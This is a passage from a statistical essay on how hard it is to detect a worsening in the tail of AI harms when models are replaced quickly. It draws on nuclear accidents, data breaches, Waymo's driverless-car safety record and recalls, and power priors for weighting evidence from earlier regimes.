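If $\lambda L$ is 2, each arrival is a harm with probability two-thirds, and the chance of 13 harms in a row is about 0.5 per cent. If $\lambda L$ is 10, that chance is 29 per cent. If $\lambda L$ is 50, the chance of 49 harms in a row is only 38 per cent, even though the average regime produces slightly more than 49. This is because exponential lifetimes vary widely, and 63 per cent of regimes end before reaching the average lifetime.

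If every regime lasted exactly $L$, the 38 per cent would rise to 58. But the chance of 13 events would fall from 29 to 21 per cent when $\lambda L$ is 10, and to about one in five million when $\lambda L$ is 2. So when harms are rare, most of the chance of detection comes from the occasional regime that lasts far longer than average. Companies replace models fairly regularly, so AI generations probably vary less in length than the exponential model assumes.

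However, the race formula underestimates the chance of detection. The values of $n$ are for a test with 80 per cent power, but fewer events may still be enough to detect a change. With five events, for example, the test detects a halved exponent 52 per cent of the time. The table therefore also gives the overall chance of detection, which averages the test's power over the possible numbers of events in a regime. This calculation assumes exponential lifetimes, a known old exponent, and a single test after the regime ends, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

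| Large harms per year | Average lifetime | $\lambda L$ | 13 events in time | Fall from 1 to 0.5 detected | 49 events in time | Fall from 1 to 0.7 detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 0.5 | Under 0.001% | 9% | Under 0.001% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 2.5 | 1% | 28% | Under 0.001% | 14% |
| 5 | 1 year | 5 | 9% | 42% | 0.01% | 20% |
| 2 | 5 years | 10 | 29% | 58% | 1% | 30% |
| 5 | 5 years | 25 | 60% | 77% | 15% | 49% |
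| 10 | 5 years | 50 | 77% | 87% | 38% | 65% |

The chance of detection passes one half when $\lambda L$ reaches about 7 for the fall to 0.5 and about 27 for the fall to 0.7, both a little over half of $n$. A change therefore goes undetected more often than not only if $\lambda L$ is below roughly half of $n$, so the condition $\lambda L < n$ is too weak for the argument.

In the first row, two-thirds of regimes produce no large harm, so there is nothing to test. If the lifetime were the seven-week median lead, $\lambda L$ would be at most 0.7 even at five large harms a year, and the results would be almost as poor.

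### When a heavier tail produces more large harms

The race formula treats $\lambda$ as independent of the tail exponent, which is reasonable if the tail changes only above the large-harm threshold. But if the exponent also falls for smaller incidents, more of them will grow into large harms, so the change the analyst is trying to detect will also raise $\lambda$.

Suppose there are 100 smaller incidents a year and the threshold for a large harm is 100 times higher than the threshold for these incidents. The yearly number of large harms is then

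$$\lambda = 100 \times 100^{-a}.$$

With an exponent of 1, there is one large harm a year. A fall to 0.5 raises the number to ten, but a fall to 0.9 raises it only to about 1.6. If the analyst knows the old rate, the time needed to detect the rise from the count alone, with the same error rates as before, is roughly as follows:

| Exponent falls from 1 to | Large harms per year | Time to detect the rise |
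|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 23 years |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 years |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 months |

Four months is enough to detect the fall to 0.5 because the old regime would seldom produce even two large harms in that time, while the new one produces about three on average. A drastic deterioration could therefore be detected within a one-year generation. Detecting the fall to 0.8 would take most of a five-year regime, and detecting the fall to 0.9 would take longer than several such regimes.

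Climate scientists also have difficulty detecting changes in the frequency of rare weather. In *Detection probability of trends in rare events*, Frei and Schar (2001) used simulations to calculate the probability of detecting a change in frequency by a factor of 1.5 in a 100-year record of seasonal counts. The probability was 60 per cent for rain so heavy that it occurs once every 30 days on average, and 20 per cent for rain that occurs once every 100 days. Even the rarer rain is several times as frequent as large harms at the working rate of 0.5 a year.

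Faster detection of drastic changes depends on strong assumptions, including that a single power law describes harms from small incidents to catastrophes. If it does, the analyst can use small incidents instead of waiting for large harms. At 100 incidents a year, collecting the 13 sizes needed to detect the exponent's fall to 0.5 would take less than seven weeks, and collecting the 557 needed to detect its fall to 0.9 would take less than six years. If small incidents follow a different distribution, the analyst can't use them this way, but a fall in their exponent also may not multiply the large harms.

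Another assumption is that the number of smaller incidents stays at 100. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), the Stanford AI Index recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. If real incidents grew at that pace and the exponent stayed at 1, large harms would also increase by more than half each year. A fall in the exponent to 0.9 would cause about the same increase. Growth in use could therefore explain a rise from one large harm a year to 1.6, though a rise to ten would be hard to explain that way.

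Clustering can also cause a false alarm. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) found that daily numbers of data breaches in the United States vary far more than they would if breaches occurred independently at a constant rate. They suggest that breach rates differ between organisations and between attackers, or that companies choose to announce breaches on the same days. If large AI harms cluster in the same way, three of them in four months could be a coincidence.

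The event rate can even fall while the tail gets heavier. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946 and analysed those that cost at least $20 million. The number of these accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards, and the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Yet the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the cost of all 174 accidents.

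Before 1980, the tail of the distribution of nuclear accident costs fell off exponentially. If we approximate those costs with an exponential distribution with the same median, the share of accidents above 200 million dollars fell from about 62 per cent before 1980 to 28 per cent afterwards, while the share above two billion rose from under 1 per cent to about 8. An analyst who counted accidents above the lower threshold would have seen only an improvement. The researchers suggest that the industry responded to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 by improving safety and reporting small accidents more fully. They also raise the possibility that better control of a complex system prevents small failures but makes extreme ones larger.

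If AI safeguards worked like this, a new generation could have fewer large harms but a worse tail. The argument from short lifetimes would then be stronger than the race formula implies, because the change that makes catastrophes worse would also make evidence arrive more slowly.

In the nuclear case, a comparison of the costs of 44 accidents before 1980 with those of 59 afterwards gave a p-value of 0.015. This probably overstates the evidence for a change in the tail, because the researchers seem to have picked 1980 after looking at the data, and their test responds to any difference between the two distributions, including the fall in the median. But there was time to study the new distribution, which showed no sign of changing again in the 35 years it took for the 59 later accidents to accumulate.

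### When large events are plentiful

Changes in data breaches are easier to detect because breaches are so frequent. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) studied 619 breaches between January 2007 and April 2015 that each exposed more than 50,000 personal records. The number of breaches hardly changed from about 75 a year, but the tail exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37 and the largest possible breach seemed to grow.

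If the exponent had fallen that far in one step from a known value, the formula for $n$ gives about 33 events to detect the change, or a little over five months of breaches. But the decline was gradual, and the researchers had to estimate its start and its slope from the same data. In a model with a constant maximum size, the p-value for the slope was 0.04 after more than eight years. A regime can therefore produce hundreds of large events and still leave only moderate evidence that the tail has changed.

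Edwards and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from 2,253 American data breaches over about ten years. They found no increase in size or frequency, and argued that the alarming growth reported in the news was the chance result of a heavy-tailed distribution. One breach in 2009 exposed 130 million credit card numbers, more than any later breach they studied.

The two results may be compatible. Edwards and colleagues included small breaches and tested whether the typical size had drifted, while keeping the spread of sizes constant. That test could easily miss a change confined to the largest breaches, and they acknowledge that the tail of their data departs from the fitted curve. The other team studied only the tail, using worldwide data, but had to leave out breaches of unknown size, almost 40 per cent of the records in their combined database. If companies became more or less willing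 to disclose the size of large breaches, the exponent could appear to change.

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) estimated a tail exponent of 0.7, with a standard error of 0.1, and found it exceptionally stable although identity losses grew strongly until July 2006. So growing losses don't necessarily mean a heavier tail. The exponent is also uncertain even when events are frequent, since the later study's starting value, 0.57, is only slightly more than one standard error below 0.7.

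### Growing use and shorter lifetimes

Wider use of AI should increase $\lambda$, the number of large harms per year, while faster replacement shortens $L$, the time available to observe them. Detection gets easier only if $\lambda$ rises proportionally faster than $L$ falls.

Trišović's estimate that the lifespan of AI models in science shrinks by 23 per cent with each later year of release provides one side of the comparison. If regimes shorten at the same pace, $\lambda$ has to grow by 30 per cent a year just to keep $\lambda L$ constant. Recorded incidents grew by about 55 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025. If large harms did too, $\lambda L$ would grow by about 20 per cent a year:

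$$1.56 \times 0.77 \approx 1.20.$$

$\lambda L$ would take more than 14 years to rise from 0.5 to 7, the value at which a halved exponent has an even chance of being detected. By then a generation would last about eight days and large harms would occur almost daily. Governments would presumably intervene long before that, so at least one of the trends can't continue that long.

The trends are also uncertain because incident reports are a poor measure of real harms. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites the security company CrowdStrike, which observed an 89 per cent yearly rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI. If large harms grew as fast as attacks, $\lambda L$ would rise by 46 per cent a year. Trišović also notes that her lifespan figures are lower limits, because she had to leave out models whose use was still rising.

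More users can't offset shorter lifetimes indefinitely. Mengesha and colleagues report that general-purpose AI has reached billions of users since 2022. If there are two billion now and the number grows by 30 per cent a year, it would exceed today's world population in a little over five years. After that, large harms could become more frequent only if each person used AI more or if people gave it more dangerous work. More dangerous work seems quite likely, since AI is spreading in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

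Growth matters most if regimes are long. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 a year and doubles every year, a regime that lasts exactly five years produces about 22 large harms on average, compared with 2.5 without growth. That would usually be enough to detect a halved exponent, and enough to detect a fall to 0.7 about half the time. But about half of the harms would occur in the final year, so the evidence would come late. In a one-year regime, the same growth would barely help, because it would raise the expected number of large harms only from 0.5 to about 0.7.

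It would also be hard to tell whether $\lambda L$ is rising or falling. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) models losses from AI catastrophes, with new kinds of risk beginning at different times. An analyst estimates the rate of each risk from the events since it began, and after $T$ years the variance of the estimate is $\lambda/T$. At 0.5 events a year, the standard error after one year is 0.7, which is larger than the rate. An analyst couldn't distinguish a doubled rate from a halved one in a one-year generation.

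### Harms that outlast models

A regime could last much longer than a generation if the same way of causing harm persists from one model to the next. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children from three public collections. Malicious uses rose sharply from the early 2020s and faster still from 2023 to 2025. They included sexual deepfakes, exploitative impersonation and help with grooming. New models replaced many leading ones in those years, but the same kinds of abuse continued.

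These cases only partly support a long $L$. They show that a type of harm can persist, but not that its size distribution stayed the same. Publicity may also explain part of the rise, because the news covers visible and shocking harms more than slow ones such as emotional dependence. Most abuse of this kind harms one person or a small group at a time, so its persistence is little evidence about events with 50 deaths.

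A longer lifetime can also come with a lower event rate. If a regime is defined by one way of causing harm, only the harms caused in that way count towards its event rate. Suppose five mechanisms, such as cyberattacks and medical errors, each cause a fifth of all large harms and each last five years. If there are 0.5 large harms a year in total, each mechanism causes 0.1 a year, and $\lambda L$ is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, the same as for a one-year regime that includes every kind of harm.

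Pooling events from different mechanisms would restore the sample size if the mechanisms had the same tail. The evidence from data breaches is divided on this too. Maillart and Sornette found the same distribution across types and sizes of organisation, but Edwards and colleagues found different distributions for deliberate thefts and accidental exposures.

### Where the argument holds

If large harms occur at a constant working rate of 0.5 a year, the argument holds for any regime lasting up to five years. Over five years, a fall in the exponent from 1 to 0.5 would go undetected 72 per cent of the time, and even a fall to one third would go undetected 56 per cent of the time. The argument could fail if use grew rapidly during a long regime, or if the change also turned many more small incidents into large harms.

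At five large harms a year, the top of the plausible range, whether an analyst detects a change depends largely on how long the regime lasts. In a one-year regime, an analyst would miss a fall to 0.5 slightly more than half the time and a fall to 0.7 four times out of five. In a five-year regime, the analyst would probably detect a fall to 0.5 and would have an even chance of detecting a fall to 0.7.

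Milder changes go undetected under almost any plausible assumptions. A 50% chance of detecting a fall to 0.8 requires $\lambda L$ to reach about 70, which means 14 large harms a year for five years. For a fall to 0.9, it requires about 62 a year. Yet a fall to 0.9 still doubles the share of large harms that exceed 1,000 times the threshold.

All these figures also depend on knowing the old exponent, which nobody knows for AI. At most two events since the start of 2023 might qualify as large harms under a broad definition of AI. With only two earlier events as a baseline, a change would have to be at least as drastic as a fall in the exponent from 1 to about 0.2 to have an even chance of being detected, no matter how many large harms the next regime produced.

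## Driverless cars and safety evidence from changing software

Researchers who study driverless cars also gather safety evidence slowly while the software changes quickly, but their problem is easier. Human drivers cause tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States, so the baseline is well known. The researchers also need to compare only death rates, without estimating a tail exponent.

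### 275 million miles without a death

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a driverless car has exactly this death rate. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is $R = 1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, and its chance of getting through $n$ miles is $R^n$. A record without deaths is convincing at the 95 per cent level once a car this dangerous would achieve it only 5 per cent of the time:

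$$R^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

The rule of three also applies here, with miles in place of years. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it allows no deaths, and even cars safer than human drivers may fail that test. Cars twice as safe would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving that far without a death, and cars ten times as safe would have a 74 per cent chance.

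Showing that driverless cars are moderately safer takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars with a true death rate 20 per cent below the human rate would need to drive more than 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving the improvement. The same fleet would take about 500 years to drive that far. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the driverless cars about 99. Chance typically moves the second number up or down by about 10, so a gap of 25 is only just wide enough to show a difference. For a 5 per cent improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

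The fatality rate for human driving, which is the baseline, would also change during such a long test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because vehicles improved.

### No version lasts long enough

Brad Templeton, who writes about robotic cars, raised a more basic problem in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*. Developers revise the software long before the miles are complete. Each revision resembles its predecessor, so the old miles still provide some evidence about the new version, but he expected no fixed version to reach hundreds of millions of miles until fleets became very large.

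His point still holds now that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a large fleet. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo released software on 20 August 2025 that another release replaced from 5 November. The fleet drove about 22 million miles in those eleven weeks, and the August release covered fewer than that because most cars received it only in mid-September. At the human rate, 22 million miles would bring 0.24 deaths on average, but the test needs 275 million miles, which would bring three. Waymo has since doubled its pace to more than four million miles a week, but a single release would still have to stay in use for about 16 months to cover that distance.

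Templeton also thought that Kalra and Paddock had set the wrong goal. Teenagers don't have to prove that they drive as well as the average adult. The state gives them a licence after a basic test and takes it away if their record is very bad. He proposed treating driverless cars the same way: test them on tracks, in simulation and with safety drivers, then let them carry customers, watch them closely, and withdraw them if they have too many accidents.

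Withdrawing a release after any death would usually catch very dangerous software but often miss moderately dangerous software. A release ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a 91 per cent chance of causing at least one death in 22 million miles. For a release twice as deadly, the chance would be only 38 per cent. A release exactly as safe as human drivers would still have a 21 per cent chance of causing a death, so the rule would raise many false alarms.

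### Two assumptions about updates

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposes two statistical methods that treat software updates in opposite ways.

The first, *conservative Bayesian inference*, uses what engineers knew before the road test. From simulations and checks on the car's backup systems, they might be 90 per cent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. That doesn't specify how dangerous the car is if they are wrong, so the method makes whatever assumption leads to the weakest conclusion. When no deaths occur, it assumes that the car either just meets the goal, with a death rate of $\varepsilon$ per mile, or is slightly worse than the human rate $p$, because a slightly worse car is the hardest unsafe car to detect.

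If $\theta$ is the engineers' initial confidence, the odds that the car meets the goal start at $\theta/(1-\theta)$ and grow with every mile that passes without a death. The claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers reaches 95 per cent confidence when the odds reach 19 to 1:

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{(p-\varepsilon)n} = 19.$$

With 90 per cent initial confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1 and the car needs 69 million miles. With 10 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 9 and it needs 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure. The two approaches agree when initial confidence is about 50 per cent. At 95 per cent the formula requires no driving at all, so the required mileage depends largely on how well the engineers can justify their initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues call justifying it an unsolved problem.

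Even with 90 per cent initial confidence, a single death raises the method's requirement from 69 million miles to almost 1.6 billion. After a death, the weakest case is that a good car would be practically perfect, with one death per million billion miles, which makes even one death strong evidence of a bad car.

Conservative Bayesian inference assumes that the risk per mile stays constant, even when the software is updated. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that changes to a car's machine-learning parts should violate this assumption. They defend it as a first approximation because simpler backup systems that change little, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, may determine the overall risk. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the method to cars that move to new operating conditions by combining evidence from the earlier miles and the new ones.

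Their second method uses *reliability-growth models*, which assume that updates make the software better. Each failure reveals a fault, engineers try to repair it, and the distance between failures grows. A model fits this trend and extrapolates it. The team applied eight such models to 528 disengagements, in which control passed from Waymo's software to a human driver, during 51 months of testing in California. Because Waymo had reported only monthly totals, the team placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated this to check whether the placement affected the results.

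After each disengagement, every model predicted the distance to the next. The researchers then checked the forecasts against the actual distances. When a model gives a 30 per cent chance that the next disengagement will come within a certain distance, the disengagement should come within that distance in about 30 per cent of such cases. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected the models for their past errors, the forecasts moved closer together, and the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

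Accurate forecasts for earlier versions don't guarantee an accurate one for the current version. The latest update could break the trend, or even make failures much more common, and the model's forecasts would not reflect this until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues also warn against treating disengagements as a measure of safety, partly because drivers who trust a better car may be slower to take over when they should.

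### Crashes instead of deaths

A simpler answer is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. He read from Kalra and Paddock's graph that about one million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each.

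Those million miles must contain no crashes. By 2015, Google's cars had been in 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles, though seven were too minor to require a report. Kalra and Paddock calculate that proving a car crashes 20 per cent less often than human drivers would take 65 million miles, less than 1 per cent of the distance needed to prove the same reduction in deaths.

Crash rates can stand in for death rates only if about the same share of crashes is fatal for both kinds of driver. For human drivers in 2013, there was one death for every 174 reported crashes. A driverless car could crash half as often as a human driver and still kill as many people if its crashes were twice as deadly.

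Early safety results depended on the outcome measured. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over 7.1 million Waymo miles in which the rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent below the human rate and the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80 per cent below it. Results for insurance claims were more consistent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower and injury claims 92 per cent lower over 25.3 million miles.

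### Waymo's pooled record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated ten years earlier. The table compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

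| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes in which any airbag opened | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Head-on crashes in which an airbag opened | 13 | 9 | Not statistically significant |
| Secondary crashes in which an airbag opened | 30 | 19 | Not statistically significant |

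The improvement in serious crashes is too large for chance to explain, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only three events. It is plausibly between about 85 and 99 per cent.

Deaths are so rare that Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference in them, and it does not publish them as a separate category. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

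The same results can also be used to test Bishop's idea. About one in 18 injury crashes involving human drivers causes a serious injury or death, compared with one in 61 for Waymo. So far, injury crashes have therefore understated Waymo's improvement over human drivers in serious crashes. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Waymo counts every alleged injury, while the human figures come from police reports and are adjusted for unreported crashes.

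However, head-on and secondary crashes make up about a third of Waymo's airbag crashes, compared with about a tenth of those expected for human drivers. If these crashes are deadlier than average, deaths will fall by a smaller percentage than airbag crashes. Crash counts are therefore useful evidence about deaths, but we can't convert one into the other with a fixed ratio.

Waymo has also used simulation to look for evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, but reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

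Waymo combines all 271.3 million miles into one total, whatever software or hardware the cars had at the time. It argues that splitting the record would leave too little data in each part, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. It assesses each new release separately before putting it on the road, and uses the pooled record to check whether that process works. The record is therefore better evidence about how Waymo develops and approves software than about the version on the road today.

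A pooled average also changes slowly when the crash rate changes. According to Waymo (2026), the reduction in serious crashes was 92 per cent after about 170 million miles, 94 per cent after 220 million, and later 95 per cent. Each figure includes all the earlier miles, so they do not independently confirm one another. If the rate of injury crashes had doubled in the latest three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 to about 79 per cent. Outside analysts can look for such a change because Waymo publishes a dated list of crashes and links to its earlier data.

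For common outcomes, one release can provide enough evidence for a useful comparison. At their average rate, Waymo's cars would have about 15 injury crashes in 22 million miles, compared with 83 for human drivers. If a new release doubled Waymo's rate, a test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would detect the change more than nine times out of ten, but it would detect a 20 per cent rise less than one time in five.

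### An update that introduced a fault

Waymo's August 2025 software release contained a fault that could not be detected from any of these counts. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes treated itself as an obstruction and drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo told NHTSA that this behaviour appeared only with the new release.

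The first known case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus occurred on 22 September. In October engineers investigated a rise in these cases and found the cause. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions. Waymo found the fault within weeks because it was monitoring a dangerous behaviour instead of waiting for injuries.

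Neither method that Zhao and colleagues proposed would have predicted this fault. Conservative Bayesian inference would have rated the new release as safe as the previous one, and a reliability-growth model would have predicted that it was a little safer.

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the company updated their software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five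 other vehicles also passed the bus. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that by November 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations had happened after it. An analyst who saw only the violations could not have told whether the old fault, a new one or a human mistake caused them.

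Other faults persist from one generation to the next. In April 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. The recall covered both the fifth and the sixth generation of its driving system, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). An analyst should pool the two generations when studying this fault, even though two successive releases of the same generation were different regimes for the school-bus fault.

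### Why other AI systems are harder to assess

Every comparison of driverless cars here divides harms by miles driven. General-purpose AI has no equally good measure of exposure. A request for a recipe and an instruction to manage a company's servers can each count as one use, but they carry very different risks.

Driving is also a stable task, and the human baseline changes slowly. Even so, Waymo had new problems when it expanded to new roads. In November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the country. Its results on city streets could not have ruled this out. General-purpose AI takes on new tasks much more frequently, and there is often no human record to compare it with.

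Finally, a single car can do only limited harm, so the frequency of serious crashes is a fair guide to the total damage. For AI harms with a heavy tail, most of the danger may come from rare, extreme events, so a low frequency doesn't mean the total damage will be small.

That limit applies to a single car, but not to a fleet running the same software. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Kalra and Paddock also mentioned cyberattacks as a possible new cause of serious crashes. An attack or a bad update could make thousands of cars fail at once, and the miles they had driven safely beforehand would be little evidence of how likely that was.

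## What evidence remains usable after a generation is replaced

Researchers could pool harmful events from several generations of AI, as Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, but some of the events would then come from systems hardly anyone still uses. Old events should get some weight, but less than new ones, and how much less depends on how much the tail exponent usually changes from one regime to the next.

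### The best weight for old events

Suppose the current regime has produced $n$ large harms and the previous one produced $m$. An analyst can estimate $\ln a$, the logarithm of the tail exponent, from either set, with an error variance of about $1/n$ for the current regime and $1/m$ for the previous one. The exponent may have changed between regimes, with rises and falls equally likely. If the change in $\ln a$ has a standard deviation of $\delta$, the old estimate has an error variance of about $1/m + \delta^2$ when applied to the current regime.

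If the analyst gives the old estimate a weight of $w$ and the new one a weight of $1-w$, the combined estimate has a variance of

$$w^2\left(\frac{1}{m}+\delta^2\right) + \frac{(1-w)^2}{n},$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{1/n}{1/n + 1/m + \delta^2}.$$

Take two new events, 20 old ones and a $\delta$ of 0.36, which means that the exponent typically falls to about 0.7 times its old value or rises to about 1.4 times. The best weight on the old estimate is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.05 + 0.13)$, or about 0.74. Nearly three-quarters of the best estimate of today's risk therefore comes from a regime that has ended. (The variance $1/n$ is rough for two events, and an exact calculation raises the weight to 0.78.)

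The old events improve the estimate. Using the two new events alone typically gives an exponent that is wrong by a factor of 2.0, using the old events alone gives one wrong by a factor of 1.5, and using both gives one wrong by a factor of 1.4.

But the combination also hides large changes. If the exponent has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and both estimates are exactly right, the combined estimate is 0.83. At that exponent, about one large harm in 300 would exceed 1,000 times the threshold, but the true share is one in 32. The weight is the best one on average over many regimes, in most of which the exponent changes by less than a factor of two, but it does badly when the exponent falls this far, which is the rare case that matters most.

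To detect a change, the analyst has to keep the two sets apart and compare them. With two new events and 20 old ones, a test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would detect the halving only a little more than a quarter of the time. The same 22 events can therefore support a fair estimate of present risk while providing almost no evidence about whether the risk has changed.

The formula also gives an exchange rate between old and new evidence. Twenty old events are worth as much as $1/(1/m + \delta^2)$ current ones:

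| Typical change in the exponent between regimes | $\delta$ | Weight on the old estimate, with 2 new and 20 old events | Worth of 20 old events | Worth of an unlimited old record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.91 | 20 current events | Unlimited |
| 10 per cent | 0.1 | 0.89 | 17 | 100 |
| A fall to 0.7 times or a rise to 1.4 times | 0.36 | 0.74 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| A halving or doubling | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

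If exponents typically halve or double between regimes, even a perfect record of the previous regime tells us only about as much about the current exponent as two current events would. How much the old record helps depends on $\delta$, the typical size of that change, which nobody knows for AI.

### Power priors

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they have data from an earlier trial of the same drug. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed a general way to discount such data. In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* describes what an analyst believes about a quantity before seeing the new data. A *power prior* builds that belief from the old data after raising their likelihood to a power $d$ between 0 and 1. At $d = 0$ the analyst ignores the old data, and at $d = 1$ old and new observations count equally.

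For a tail exponent this has a simple meaning: each old event counts as a fraction $d$ of an event. If the analyst has no other prior information, the most probable exponent is

$$\hat a = \frac{n + d\,m}{\sum_{\text{new}} \ln(x_i/x_0) + d \sum_{\text{old}} \ln(x_j/x_0)}.$$

The choice of $d$ is the difficult part. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, derived a guide value by assuming that the old and new quantities both vary around a common average. In the notation used here, and for roughly normal estimates, it is

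$$d = \frac{1}{1 + m\delta^2}.$$

With 20 old events and a $\delta$ of 0.36, $d$ is 0.28, so the 20 events count as 5.6, as in the table. Each old event counts for less as the old record grows, which keeps a very long record from overwhelming a few new events.

An example from AIDS research shows how much the discount can matter. Both papers analyse a trial of the drug zidovudine in 183 patients, with an earlier trial of 823 patients as the old data. When Chen and Ibrahim ignored the earlier trial, the 95 per cent interval for the treatment effect ran from −0.80 to 0.70, where negative values mean that the drug helped. When they gave it full weight, the interval ran from −0.65 to −0.11, which is clear evidence of a benefit. At their guide value of 0.415, it ran from −0.72 to 0.04, which narrowly includes zero, meaning no effect.

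Ibrahim and Chen advise against relying on a single weight and recommend repeating the analysis with both small and large ones. *The power prior* (Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes later uses of power priors in fields including genetics and engineering. For AI harms, $\delta$ is little more than a guess, so a conclusion that holds at only one value of $\delta$ deserves little trust.

Old data can also make a change easier to detect. Ibrahim and Chen describe an experiment where four of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a certain tumour, compared with none of 50 unexposed animals. The p-value is 0.12, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If a long series of earlier experiments shows that unexposed animals almost never get this tumour, the same four cases become statistically significant. The old data help because they describe only unexposed animals, so they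 make the baseline more precise without being pooled with the new cases. An analyst who wants to detect a tail change should likewise use the old events only to estimate the baseline.

### Learning how much regimes vary

If the analyst has data from many earlier regimes, $\delta$ can be estimated from the differences between them, though part of those differences is chance. With $n$ events in each regime, the estimated log exponents have a variance of about $\tau^2 + 1/n$, where $\tau$ is the real spread between regimes. Subtracting $1/n$ from the observed variance leaves an estimate of $\tau^2$. A change from one regime to the next involves two regimes, so $\delta^2 = 2\tau^2$.

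Ibrahim and Chen summarise 70 earlier studies of tumours in one strain of laboratory mouse, with about 50 animals per study. The studies averaged 12.4 tumours each, with a standard deviation of 9.4. If all the studies had shared the same underlying tumour rate, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 3. So even studies of the same strain can differ far more than an analyst who simply merged them would assume.

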